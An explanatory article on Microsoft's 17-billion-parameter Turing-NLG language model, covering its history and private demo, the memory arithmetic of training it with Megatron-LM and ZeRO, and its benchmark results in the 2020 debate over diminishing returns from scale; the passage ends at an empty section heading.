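# Microsoft's Turing-NLG, the largest dense language model of early 2020

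## What was Turing-NLG, and what did Microsoft release?

Turing Natural Language Generation (Turing-NLG or T-NLG) is a language model with 17 billion parameters that Microsoft announced on 10 February 2020. It was developed by Project Turing, a Microsoft group that built deep learning systems for products such as Bing and Office. It was the largest published dense language model until OpenAI posted its paper on the much larger GPT-3 on 28 May. Microsoft described T-NLG in a blog post and opened a private demo to a small group of academics. It did not release the model, but it released for free the software library that had made the training feasible.

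### The basic terms

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it estimates how likely every token in its vocabulary is to come next. For a text made of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the probability of the whole is the product of the predictions at each step:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

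To generate text, the program picks a token from the predicted distribution, adds it to the end of the text and repeats. The continuation can serve as an answer if the text so far is a question, or as a summary if it is a long document.

The predictions depend on parameters, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, engineers run a very large body of text through the network, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. The text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it. Engineers can then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples of a particular task, such as articles paired with summaries.

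T-NLG is a transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which adds information from earlier tokens' lists to each token's list, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each list separately. During training, a transformer processes all positions in a text at once, while older recurrent networks had to process them in order. This suits GPUs, the parallel processors used for most such training.

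Microsoft's announcement post, *Turing-NLG* (2020), gives the model's dimensions as 78 layers with a width of 4,256 numbers, which determines almost all of the parameter count. In the standard design, each layer has four square matrices of that width in its attention step and the equivalent of eight more in its feed-forward step. T-NLG's layers should therefore hold about $12 \times 78 \times 4256^2 \approx 16.95$ billion parameters. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, roughly what GPT-2 used, would add another 0.2 billion. The same calculation for GPT-2, with 48 layers of width 1,600, gives 1.5 billion.

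### The size record, and what it leaves out

Transformer language models had been growing fast for more than a year when T-NLG appeared. The table lists the largest in order of publication, with GPT-3 added at the end.

| Model | Developer | Published | Parameters | Multiple of the model above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Google | October 2018 | 340 million | |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 4.4 |
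| Megatron 8.3B | NVIDIA | September 2019 | 8.3 billion | 5.5 |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion | 1.3 |
| T-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion | 1.5 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 10.3 |

Press reports at the time tended to skip T5. VentureBeat called Megatron, which NVIDIA had described in *Megatron-LM* (2019), the second-biggest transformer, and so presented T-NLG as doubling the record. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the GPT-3 paper, places T5 between the two, which makes T-NLG one and a half times the size of the next-largest model. The omission is partly excusable because T5 has separate halves for reading the input and writing the output, and each token passes through only one of them. When Brown and colleagues estimated the computation behind each model, they counted half of T5's parameters as active for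 each token. On that count, T5 uses less computation per token than Megatron 8.3B.

Microsoft's own phrase was "the largest model ever published", and taken literally it was wrong. Three years earlier, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, had presented models with up to 137 billion parameters, eight times as many as T-NLG. Those models were sparse: they used only a small part of themselves on any given token. Their key component was a layer containing many small networks, or experts, $E_1, \dots, E_n$, together with a gating network $G$ that scores the experts for each input $x$ and sets nearly all the scores to zero. The output is

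$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{n} G(x)_i\,E_i(x)$$

and the computer can skip every expert whose score is zero. In one series of tests the largest layer had 4,096 experts, of which four ran on each input.

Because a sparse model uses only some of its parameters at a time, it can be large without needing as much computation as a dense model of the same size. One sparse model with 4.3 billion parameters beat the best published result on a benchmark of news sentences, using 6 percent of the computation that the previous best model used for the same number of passes over the training data. That earlier model had 151 million parameters in its main layers and used all of them every time. Since a parameter in a sparse model requires much less computation than one in a dense model, the two kinds need separate size records. T-NLG held the record for dense models. When Brown and colleagues at OpenAI presented GPT-3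 in May 2020, they compared its size only with that of earlier "non-sparse" models.

### Project Turing and Microsoft's position in 2019

Project Turing started as an attempt to improve how search handled questions. Rangan Majumder, who managed a search and AI group within Bing, told the Microsoft Research Podcast (2020) that the project began in about 2016, when questions were the fastest-growing type of query. Keyword matching failed because questions often use different words from the passages that answer them, so the team turned to deep learning to match by meaning across the web. A Business Insider report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Microsoft's Project Turing is Building AI to Rival Google and Open AI*, instead dates the start to 2017 and credits Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, with assembling the team. The interest in generating text grew out of the same work. Majumder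 said passages from web pages were often too long to show as answers and had to be rewritten.

By 2020 Microsoft was describing Project Turing as an applied research group whose work was going into Bing, Office and Xbox, which explains its argument for building T-NLG. Corby Rosset, the applied scientist who signed the post, wrote that larger models with more varied pretraining data did better on many tasks and needed fewer examples of each. Microsoft therefore thought it more efficient to train one large central model and share it than to train a new model for every task. Majumder made the same case on budget grounds, saying it would be prohibitively expensive for each product team to try to build its own very large model. He also recalled assigning ten of about a hundred search staff to large transformers, and said that within a few months they had shipped an improvement bigger than everything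 the other ninety had done.

That anecdote concerns search, where Microsoft was using much smaller models than T-NLG, and costs change with model size. Sharing one model saves on training but can make each use more expensive. Majumder said that the Turing models for search, which had 300 to 600 million parameters, at first took about 600 milliseconds per run, too slow for a results page that needed several runs. Engineers cut this to five milliseconds with special hardware and software. T-NLG was roughly thirty to sixty times larger than those models, and Microsoft published no figures on what it cost to run.

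On 12 June 2019 Scott emailed Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates about the AI work at OpenAI and Google, and wrote that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale". He said Microsoft had needed about six months to reproduce BERT-large, even though Google had already published the template, because "our infrastructure wasn't up to the task". Google had meanwhile put BERT into its products and moved on to bigger models. Scott also described the deep learning teams in Microsoft's product groups as very small. The email, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019), became public in 2024 through the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google, with large parts redacted.

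Scott was making the case for a deal with OpenAI, which gave him a reason to describe Microsoft's own position pessimistically. Nadella replied the same day that the email explained "why I want us to do this", and copied in the chief financial officer. Confino (2024) recounts in *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* that Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that year. Still, the six months for BERT-large is a concrete figure from a private message, and it makes a useful baseline. Eight months after the email, Microsoft announced a model fifty times the size of BERT-large. The legible parts of the email do not mention Project Turing, so a direct link between Scott's alarm and T-NLG is a guess, though a reasonable one because Majumder's group reported up to Scott.

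### The announcement and the private demo

The announcement opened with a two-sentence summary that T-NLG had written. It covered the model's size, its claimed improvement on the state of the art and a planned demo for academics. Microsoft left in the marker that the model produces at the end of a text. The summary reads well and agrees with the rest of the post. But Microsoft chose which sample to print, so the summary illustrates what the model could do without showing how often it could do it.

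Microsoft first published this post at 17:04 GMT on 10 February 2020, according to the post's publishing record. A revision on 13 February also reset the displayed date, so timelines that copied that date, such as the entry in DeepSpeed's *Turing-NLG* (2020), place the model's appearance three days late. BigDATAwire's *Microsoft Details Massive, 17-Billion Parameter Language Model* (2020), published on 12 February, confirms the earlier date by referring to a post of 10 February. The GPT-3 paper came out 108 days after the post was first published.

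The demo covered three functions: free-form writing, question answering and summarization. Microsoft offered it to "a small set of users within the academic community" for testing and feedback, and didn't say why it was keeping the demo private. Majumder explained why on the podcast six weeks later. He had wanted to share the demo page with everybody, but first asked a few colleagues who were good at hacking to try to break it. Within a couple of hours they got the model to produce offensive text. He feared that one or two such examples would outweigh the good impression made by everything else, and the team decided on a controlled release. By his account, he was worried partly about harm and partly about Microsoft's reputation.

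Anyone outside that small group had only the post to rely on. The Register's *Meet Clippy 9000* (2020) reports that a Microsoft spokesperson, asked about a paper, said the company anticipated "no additional papers" beyond the announcements. The Register also complained that the benchmark results were hard to verify because Microsoft had not explained how it ran the tests. None of the academics who tried the demo seems to have published an account of it.

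On the same day, Microsoft open-sourced DeepSpeed, the library that let it train the model on fewer GPUs, for use with PyTorch, a common framework for neural networks. Other laboratories with the necessary hardware could adopt the method, but they could not examine T-NLG, Microsoft's main example of what the method could do. Majumder told the podcast that open-sourcing was becoming the new way of publishing, because a paper may not be reproducible, while open code lets people test whether something works. DeepSpeed met that standard, but Microsoft published neither open code nor a paper for T-NLG.

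VentureBeat compared the private demo with the handling of GPT-2 and of Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters from January 2020. All three companies held back their best model at first, but OpenAI and Google published more about theirs than Microsoft did about T-NLG. In February 2019, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 and the weights (the trained parameters) of its smallest version. It argued publicly that the full model might be misused and released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model that November. Google did not release Meena's weights but published a paper that included its evaluation method. Microsoft's announcement of T-NLG did not discuss risks.

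In May 2020 Microsoft called T-NLG the "largest publicly available AI language model in the world" and promised to begin open-sourcing its Turing models soon. But T-NLG had been offered only as a private demo, which is not public availability in the ordinary sense. That September Microsoft announced a limited release to selected customers of its Turing models for representing text, which are used for search and classification, but not of the model for generating text. An academic access program followed in 2021. In *Tapping into Large Language Models with Microsoft’s Turing Academic Program*, Horvitz and Tiwary list the models on offer, which include a 530-billion-parameter successor to T-NLG but not the 17-billion-parameter T-NLG itself. There is no sign that Microsoft ever released T-NLG's weights.

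## How was a model of this size trained on 256 GPUs?

Microsoft trained T-NLG on 16 DGX-2 servers with 16 V100 GPUs each, according to NVIDIA's *Microsoft Trains Turing-NLG, World’s Largest Transformer Language Model* (2020). The main obstacle was memory, since a V100 has at most 32 GB and the weights, gradients and optimizer data for a model of this size take up about 272 GB. Microsoft split each copy of the model across four GPUs with NVIDIA's Megatron-LM code, then used ZeRO, part of its own DeepSpeed library, to divide the optimizer data among 64 copies.

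### Where the memory goes

In each training step, the GPUs run a batch of text through the network (the forward pass). They then work back from the prediction errors to find how a small change in each parameter would affect those errors (the backward pass). This produces one number per parameter, its gradient, and an optimizer uses the gradients to adjust the parameters. NVIDIA used an optimizer called Adam for Megatron 8.3B, and Microsoft said it had copied NVIDIA's settings. For every parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the recent gradients (the momentum) and another of their squares (the variance).

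Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, add up the memory this requires. In mixed-precision training, GPUs do most of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers because it is faster. Each parameter therefore needs 2 bytes for its value and 2 for its gradient. Many adjustments are too small to register in 16 bits, so the optimizer also keeps a 32-bit copy of the parameter, along with the momentum and variance in 32 bits. These take 4 bytes each. For a model with $\Psi$ parameters, the total in bytes is

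$$2\Psi + 2\Psi + (4+4+4)\Psi = 16\Psi$$

Training a model with 17 billion parameters takes 272 GB of memory for the weights, gradients and optimizer data. The 16-bit weights take up only 34 GB. Three quarters of the total is optimizer data, which is not needed after training.

Training also takes memory for activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass produces and the backward pass uses. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, needs about 60 GB for activations when it processes 32 sequences of about a thousand tokens. Activation checkpointing cuts this to about 8 GB by saving only some of the activations and recalculating the rest during the backward pass, which adds about a third to the computation. NVIDIA used checkpointing for Megatron 8.3B.

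### Two ways to divide the work

The simplest way to use many GPUs is data parallelism. Each GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes a different share of the batch. The GPUs then average their gradients, in an exchange called an all-reduce, and make the same update to their copies. This is efficient because the GPUs communicate only once per step. But it doesn't reduce the memory each GPU needs, and Rajbhandari and colleagues found that a 32 GB GPU runs out of memory above about 1.4 billion parameters.

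Larger models need model parallelism. Megatron-LM uses a form of it called tensor slicing, which gives each GPU a part of every layer. A feed-forward step multiplies its input $X$ by a matrix $A$, applies a nonlinear function called GeLU and multiplies the result by a matrix $B$. To divide this between two GPUs, Megatron-LM cuts $A$ by columns and $B$ by rows:

$$\mathrm{GeLU}(XA)\,B=\mathrm{GeLU}(XA_1)\,B_1+\mathrm{GeLU}(XA_2)\,B_2$$

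Each GPU can calculate one term alone, and the two only need to communicate to add the terms. If Megatron-LM cut $A$ by rows instead, the GPUs would also have to communicate before applying GeLU, because GeLU of a sum is not the sum of the GeLUs. The attention step in each of T-NLG's layers has 28 heads, which are separate attention calculations that run in parallel. Each head works on 152 of the 4,256 numbers that represent a token. Megatron-LM gives every GPU an equal share of the heads.

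One drawback is that the GPUs have to exchange results often. Rajbhandari and colleagues count six all-reduces per layer with activation checkpointing, two each in the forward pass, the recalculation and the backward pass. T-NLG's 78 layers therefore require 468 for each batch that a copy of the model processes. Slicing also leaves each GPU with smaller matrices, which it multiplies less efficiently. In *Megatron-LM*, NVIDIA's researchers measured the combined effect on a model with 1.2 billion parameters, keeping the batch size fixed. Two GPUs were 1.64 times as fast as one, four were 2.34 times as fast, and eight were 2.98 times as fast.

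Those tests ran inside a single server, where the connections are fast. Rajbhandari and colleagues give the bandwidth per link as 300 GB per second inside a DGX-2 server and 12.5 GB per second between servers, over InfiniBand. When they used Megatron-LM to slice a 40-billion-parameter model across two DGX-2 servers, each GPU reached about 5 teraflops (trillion operations per second), less than 5 percent of its peak. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) later recommended slicing a model across no more GPUs than one server contains.

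T-NLG was close to the largest model that could fit in the memory of one 16-GPU server. NVIDIA's researchers expected any model above 16 billion parameters to need more memory than that, but Rajbhandari and colleagues got 20 billion to fit.

### How ZeRO saves memory

ZeRO reduces the memory that data parallelism wastes. With 64 copies of a model, the cluster stores the same optimizer data 64 times. ZeRO divides the duplicated data among the copies, in three cumulative stages. The table shows Rajbhandari and colleagues' formulas for $N$ copies, where $\Psi$ is the number of parameters each GPU would hold without ZeRO. The last column applies them to T-NLG, for which $\Psi$ is 4.25 billion after slicing four ways and $N$ is 64.

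| Stage | What the copies divide | Bytes per GPU | Numbers each GPU communicates per step | T-NLG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ZeRO | Nothing | $16\Psi$ | $2\Psi$ | 68 GB |
| 1 | Optimizer data | $4\Psi + 12\Psi/N$ | $2\Psi$ | 17.8 GB |
| 2 | Optimizer data and gradients | $2\Psi + 14\Psi/N$ | $2\Psi$ | 9.4 GB |
| 3 | Optimizer data, gradients and weights | $16\Psi/N$ | $3\Psi$ | 1.1 GB |

Stages 1 and 2 need no extra communication because ZeRO fits the optimizer's work between the two steps of an all-reduce. In an ordinary all-reduce, each GPU first receives the average for one part of the gradients, and then the GPUs send these parts to each other. Each step moves $\Psi$ numbers. With ZeRO, each GPU updates the parameters for its part after the first step, and the GPUs then exchange updated parameters instead of gradients. In stage 2, a GPU also deletes each gradient outside its own part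 as soon as it has sent it.

Stage 3 requires more communication. Each GPU stores only some of the weights, so it has to receive the rest from the other GPUs in the forward pass, discard them after use, and receive them again in the backward pass. Together with the gradients, this brings the communication volume to $3\Psi$, 1.5 times that of ordinary data parallelism.

Only stage 3 of ZeRO could have made slicing unnecessary for T-NLG. Without slicing, each GPU would need at least 68 GB with stage 1 and about 35 GB with stage 2, both more than a V100 has. But Microsoft had not built stage 3 when it announced the model, so it combined ZeRO with Megatron-LM's slicing.

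### From 1,024 GPUs to 256

According to Microsoft's announcement post, DeepSpeed cut the number of slices from 16 to 4 and the number of GPUs needed to train with a batch of 512 sequences from 1,024 to 256. Memory tests by Rajbhandari and colleagues, all with 64 copies of a model, explain these numbers. With Megatron-LM alone, they could run models of up to 10 billion parameters with 8 slices and 20 billion with 16. With stage 1 of ZeRO, the limits were 12.5 billion with 2 slices and 25 billion with 4. If the number of slices has to be a power of two, a 17-billion-parameter model needs 16 slices without ZeRO and 4 with it.

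Both arrangements have the same number of copies:

$$\frac{1024}{16}=\frac{256}{4}=64$$

Each copy of the model processes 8 of the 512 sequences in a step. A 16-GPU server holds one copy in the older arrangement and four in the newer one, which explains Microsoft's other claim, that the batch per server grew fourfold. All three fourfold improvements are measures of the same change. Each GPU now held and processed four times as much of the model but used almost the same amount of memory, 17.8 GB when the model was split into 4 slices using ZeRO, compared with 17 GB for 16 slices without it.

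Microsoft also claimed a threefold gain in throughput, the amount of text processed in a given time. Microsoft's *ZeRO & DeepSpeed* (2020), published alongside the announcement, attributes this to less slicing and larger batches. A formula from Narayanan and colleagues supports the direction of the effect. It gives the traffic caused by slicing as proportional to $(t-1)/t$ for $t$ slices, so going from 16 slices to 4 cuts each GPU's traffic per batch by a fifth while quadrupling its computation. Each GPU therefore sends one fifth as much slicing data per operation as it would with 16 slices. Avoiding the slow links between servers does not explain the gain, since even 16 slices would have stayed inside one DGX-2.

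The size of the threefold gain is harder to check, because Megatron-LM alone could not run T-NLG. It gives each GPU an equal number of attention heads, and T-NLG's 28 heads cannot be divided evenly among 16 GPUs. The threefold figure must therefore come from a somewhat different model or from an estimate, and Microsoft did not specify which. The DeepSpeed team presented the incompatibility as a point in its library's favor, writing that DeepSpeed took the model "from infeasible to run to feasible and efficient to train". But the obstacle was small, because a width of 4,256 also divides evenly into 32 heads, which Megatron-LM could have split 16 ways with no change in the parameter count. NVIDIA's tests on Megatron 8.3B suggest that the extra heads would have slowed training only slightly. In those tests, going from 24 to 32 heads reduced scaling efficiency from 80 to 77 percent.

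If each GPU became three times as productive, 256 of them did the work of 768, so 1,024 GPUs running at the original speed would still have finished in about three quarters of the time. They would have used three times as many GPU-hours. Microsoft's claim that Megatron-LM "needed" 1,024 GPUs assumes that every copy of the model handles its whole share of the batch at once. Engineers can instead run several smaller batches and add up the gradients before each adjustment to the model, which allows a batch of 512 on fewer GPUs but takes longer.

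### Which version of ZeRO?

Microsoft's accounts differ on how much of ZeRO it used for T-NLG. In February 2020 the DeepSpeed team wrote that it had trained the model with stage 1 and planned to add stages 2 and 3. In the May 2020 version of their paper, Rajbhandari and colleagues wrote that T-NLG was "trained end-to-end using ZeRO-100B", their name for a package that combines stage 2 with several ways of saving memory on activations. One of these divides the saved activations among the GPUs that share a copy of the model, whereas Megatron-LM stores all of them on each GPU.

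The February account is more likely to be right. It dates from the day of the announcement and specifies the stage. Microsoft's *ZeRO-2 & DeepSpeed* (2020), published that May, confirmed that the February release contained only stage 1 and presented the rest as new. Stage 1 was also sufficient, since tests with 4 slices and 256 GPUs handled up to 25 billion parameters. Microsoft may have had an unreleased version of stage 2 when it trained T-NLG, but then its February statement would have been wrong.

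The disagreement mostly affects estimates of training speed. Rajbhandari and colleagues report that ZeRO-100B sustained 41.4 teraflops per GPU on T-NLG, about a third of a V100's peak. NVIDIA had reached about 29.5 teraflops per GPU on Megatron 8.3B with 512 GPUs. The 41.4 figure appears only in the May paper, so it may come from a later test with the improved software instead of the run that produced the model.

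### The training run

Microsoft trained T-NLG for 300,000 steps, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 157 billion tokens. These numbers match those for Megatron 8.3B, and Microsoft said it had used the same settings and learning schedule to make the results comparable.

The published schedules differ in one respect, however. Both raise the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, to $1.5\times10^{-4}$ over roughly the first 3,000 steps and then lower it along a cosine curve. NVIDIA spread the decline over the remaining 297,000 steps and stopped it at $10^{-5}$. Microsoft gave the length of its decline as 500,000 steps, although training ended at 300,000. On a standard cosine curve falling to zero, the rate at that point would still have been

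$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{296{,}800\,\pi}{500{,}000}\right)\times 1.5\times10^{-4}\approx 5.3\times10^{-5}$$

or about five times NVIDIA's final rate. Models usually improve as the rate falls towards the end of training, so T-NLG may have finished somewhat short of what the same computation could have achieved. Microsoft did not explain the choice. It may have planned a longer run.

Microsoft disclosed only that it used "the same type of data" as NVIDIA. For Megatron 8.3B, NVIDIA had combined Wikipedia with three collections of web text: OpenWebText, RealNews (news articles) and CC-Stories (story-like pages). It removed documents shorter than 128 tokens, near-duplicates, and the Wikipedia articles that appear in the test set of WikiText-103, a benchmark it planned to use. It also left out a collection of books that overlaps with the LAMBADA test. This left 174 GB of text in about 40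 million documents, according to NVIDIA's *MegatronLM* (2019).

NVIDIA needed 68,507 steps, or about 36 billion tokens, to go through this text once. If Microsoft's collection was the same size, T-NLG's 157 billion training tokens amount to $300{,}000/68{,}507\approx4.4$ passes through it. Microsoft may not have used identical files or applied the same filters.

Microsoft did not publish the amount of computation either, but the standard estimate is straightforward. For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. With $P$ parameters and $T$ tokens, the total is

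$$6PT \approx 6\times(17\times10^{9})\times(157\times10^{9})\approx1.6\times10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, lists the same figure for T-NLG, along with 256 processors. This only weakly confirms the figure, because the group may well have used the same formula.

At 41.4 teraflops per GPU, 256 GPUs would need about 17.5 days to perform the total number of operations. This assumes that the 41.4 teraflops exclude the operations spent on recalculating activations. If the figure includes those operations, the formula needs a factor of 8 instead of 6, as in Narayanan and colleagues' estimate of training time, and the run would have taken about 23 days. Each step would have taken five to seven seconds.

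Both estimates assume that all 256 GPUs ran throughout at the speed reported in May. The same calculation gives 25 to 33 days at the 29.5 teraflops that NVIDIA achieved with Megatron 8.3B. Trial runs, interruptions and the later fine-tuning for summaries and question answering would add to the computing time Microsoft spent on the model.

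## How good was it, and did its results show that scaling was slowing?

T-NLG set records on two standard language benchmarks, but it beat Megatron 8.3B, a model half its size, by only a small margin on each. In April 2020 a group of academic and industry researchers cited these small margins as a sign of diminishing returns from larger models trained on text. A month later OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which scored much higher. Greater scale did bring large gains, but each doubling in size tended to add less accuracy than the one before.

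### The two benchmarks

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. *Megatron-LM* gives the formula that NVIDIA used:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T_o}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens the model reads and $T_o$ is the number of words and punctuation marks in the text. On average, a model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about each word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

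The benchmark text, WikiText-103, consists of Wikipedia articles. Its test set has 245,566 words and punctuation marks, which NVIDIA split into 270,329 tokens for its Megatron 8.3B model. To calculate perplexity, NVIDIA divided the model's total loss by the number of words and punctuation marks, which makes models with different vocabularies comparable. Dividing by the number of tokens would have lowered Megatron 8.3B's perplexity from 10.81 to about 8.7. NVIDIA also gave the model nearly a thousand tokens of context for each prediction. Microsoft probably used the same procedure, since it wanted comparable results.

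LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from a novel. Its creators looked for passages where people could guess the word from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone. They also discarded passages that simple language models could complete. *The LAMBADA dataset* (2016) reports that every model they tried did worse than picking a random capitalized word from the passage, which was right 7 percent of the time.

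The table compares T-NLG with the three models NVIDIA trained. T-NLG's scores come from *Bigger is Better*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Rajbhandari and colleagues give the same perplexity.

| Model | Parameters | WikiText-103 perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron 355M | 355 million | 19.31 | 45.18% |
| Megatron 2.5B | 2.5 billion | 12.76 | 61.73% |
| Megatron 8.3B | 8.3 billion | 10.81 | 66.51% |
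| T-NLG | 17 billion | 10.21 | 67.98% |

OpenAI had reported 63.24 percent on LAMBADA for GPT-2, but it used a filter to get that score. The filter ruled out common words such as "the", which a language model may predict because its input doesn't indicate that the next word is the passage's last. Microsoft noted in its announcement that neither Megatron nor T-NLG used such a filter, so T-NLG's lead of 4.7 points over GPT-2 understates the difference between the models.

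Outsiders could not reproduce T-NLG's results without the model, but a laboratory with enough GPUs could have trained and tested something similar, because both benchmarks are public and NVIDIA had open-sourced its training code. NVIDIA's researchers accepted the scores and added to their own paper that T-NLG's results highlighted "the value of larger models". But they also described T-NLG as a collaboration with NVIDIA, so their acceptance is not independent confirmation.

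### Question answering and summarization

Microsoft also tested T-NLG on two tasks closer to its products. One was answering questions in full sentences, whereas search engines often show a passage with the relevant words highlighted. Given a passage about the singer Jason Mraz and asked who he had been engaged to, T-NLG wrote that "Jason Mraz was engaged to Tristan Prettyman."

Microsoft had at most 100,000 training examples for this task, each with a question, a passage and an answer. It compared T-NLG with its previous system, an LSTM (an older kind of recurrent network). Human annotators rated both systems' answers for factual and grammatical correctness, because automatic scores based on overlap with a reference answer can miss a fluent but false sentence. Microsoft said T-NLG outperformed the LSTM after training on only a few thousand examples, even though the LSTM had trained on the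 whole set several times. This mattered commercially because labeled examples are expensive to collect.

The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from T-NLG's size. T-NLG was also a pretrained transformer, and a much smaller pretrained transformer might also have beaten the LSTM. Microsoft did not report testing one on this task.

T-NLG could also answer questions without being given a passage, using what it had learned in pretraining. Microsoft called this "zero shot" question answering, although the term usually means a test without worked examples. Microsoft illustrated the ability with sample answers.

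The other task was summarization. Microsoft fine-tuned T-NLG on nearly all the public summarization datasets at once, about four million examples. It compared the model with PEGASUS, a Google model with 568 million parameters whose pretraining was designed for summarization. The measure was ROUGE, which counts the words and word pairs that a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary can use different words from the reference, so Microsoft acknowledged that ROUGE was flawed and also printed some of T-NLG's summaries.

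One of these samples summarizes a Microsoft announcement about carbon emissions. It is fluent but introduces the company's new climate innovation fund twice. Microsoft chose the samples, presumably to show the model at its best, so such repetition was probably not rare.

Microsoft presented the summarization work as needing "less supervision", which seems odd for a model fine-tuned on four million examples. It argued that few people write summaries of emails, spreadsheets or slides, so a model has to learn to summarize them from other kinds of document. That plan is reasonable, but the public datasets could not show whether it worked on office documents. Microsoft also said T-NLG outperformed all the summarization techniques it had previously used, which is a weaker claim than outperforming every rival.

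### The dispute over diminishing returns

*Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) argued that a model cannot learn everything about meaning from text. It described five widening sources of experience: small text collections, the internet, perception, physical action and social interaction. Most language research relied on the second. A model trained on internet text might learn, for example, that oranges and baseballs both roll, but not how they feel or how easily they deform.

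"Experience Grounds Language" used LAMBADA as its example of diminishing returns, noting that GPT-2, Megatron 8.3B and T-NLG performed "within a few points of each other", all below 68 percent. The paper's first version, from 21 April, concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward".

Brown and colleagues quoted that sentence in the GPT-3 paper. They summarized the evidence as a gain of 1.5 points from doubling the model's size, and replied that they found the path "still promising". GPT-3 scored 76.2 percent zero-shot, 8.2 points above T-NLG, and 86.4 percent with 15 worked examples in the prompt.

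The few-shot examples were passages with a blank at the end, each followed by the missing word. They showed the model that exactly one word was needed. GPT-2 had lacked this information, which OpenAI's filter had partly supplied. The 10-point gain from few-shot prompting may therefore reflect a clearer task more than a better understanding of the passages.

Bisk and colleagues revised their paper twice, the last time on 2 November. In the final version, they dropped the phrase about the path forward. They called GPT-3's 8-point gain impressive but noted that a quarter of the test remained unsolved. They wrote that more scale would bring further gains, "but the slope of the increase is quickly decreasing". These figures use only GPT-3's zero-shot score. With examples in the prompt, it left about 14 percent of the test unsolved.

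### How well does the evidence support each side?

OpenAI trained smaller versions of GPT-3 on the same mixture of data, which allows a closer look at the effect of size.

| Model | LAMBADA, zero-shot | LAMBADA, few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 2.7B | 67.1% | 78.1% |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 70.3% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3 13B | 72.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-3 175B | 76.2% | 86.4% |
| T-NLG (17B) | 68.0% | Not reported |

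Brown and colleagues wrote that the 2.7-billion-parameter model outperformed T-NLG, comparing the smaller model's few-shot score with T-NLG's zero-shot score. When neither model was given examples, the smaller one scored slightly lower. Few-shot prompts added 8.8 points for both the 6.7-billion and the 13-billion-parameter models, so they might have helped T-NLG by a similar amount.

The 6.7-billion-parameter model's zero-shot score is better evidence for OpenAI's position. That model beat T-NLG by 2.3 points with well under half the parameters. Its training also took less computation, about $1.2\times10^{22}$ operations against an estimated $1.6\times10^{22}$ for T-NLG, although it used nearly twice as many tokens. If T-NLG could have scored higher with the same computation, its small lead over Megatron 8.3B is weak evidence about the limits of scale.

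This comparison is also flawed, because GPT-3's training data overlapped with the LAMBADA test. OpenAI had tried to remove the overlapping text, but a bug made its filter fail on long documents such as books. Of the 5,153 test passages, 2,209 (43 percent) shared a run of 13 words with the training data. NVIDIA had used a different measure and found that at most 1.4 percent of the test's eight-word sequences appeared in its own training data.

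The overlap seems to have made little difference to GPT-3's few-shot score. Brown and colleagues found that the model got 86.9 percent of the overlapping passages right and 86.0 percent of the others. They acknowledged that the non-overlapping passages might be easier, which would hide an effect of memorization. But across OpenAI's benchmarks, the pattern was not noticeably different for smaller models, which are less able to memorize.

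OpenAI also used its own variant of LAMBADA. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reports that switching from the official version to OpenAI's raised the accuracy of another model, T0, from 27.8 to 40.5 percent. T0 was much weaker on this test than GPT-3 or T-NLG, so the effect on them could be quite different. The same paper suggests that overlap may have inflated GPT-3's score, but it mistakenly gives the clean share, 57 percent, as the overlapping share.

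The evidence Bisk and colleagues used was also weak. T-NLG's 1.5-point lead over Megatron 8.3B amounts to about 76 passages. On a test this size, each model's score has a standard error of about 0.65 points, so chance could account for much of the lead. Including GPT-2's filtered score also made progress look slower than it was.

Their revised claim about the slope does not fit the models they listed, either. Scores rose by 1.4 points per doubling of size from Megatron 8.3B to T-NLG, and by 2.4 from T-NLG to GPT-3. But those models had different training data, and comparisons within each family support the claim better. NVIDIA's models gained 5.9 points per doubling from 355 million to 2.5 billion parameters, then 2.8 up to 8.3 billion. The zero-shot gains between successive GPT-3 models in the table were 2.4, 2.3 and 1.0 points per doubling. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing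 NLG 530B* (2022) reports that T-NLG's successor, with 530 billion parameters, scored only 0.4 points more than GPT-3 zero-shot.

Gains in a percentage score must eventually slow, because the score cannot rise above 100. The highest achievable zero-shot score is probably lower, because some passages have more than one sensible continuation. The few-shot gains per doubling were 0.8, 2.3 and 1.4 points, which is not a steady decline.

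### What the scaling law predicted

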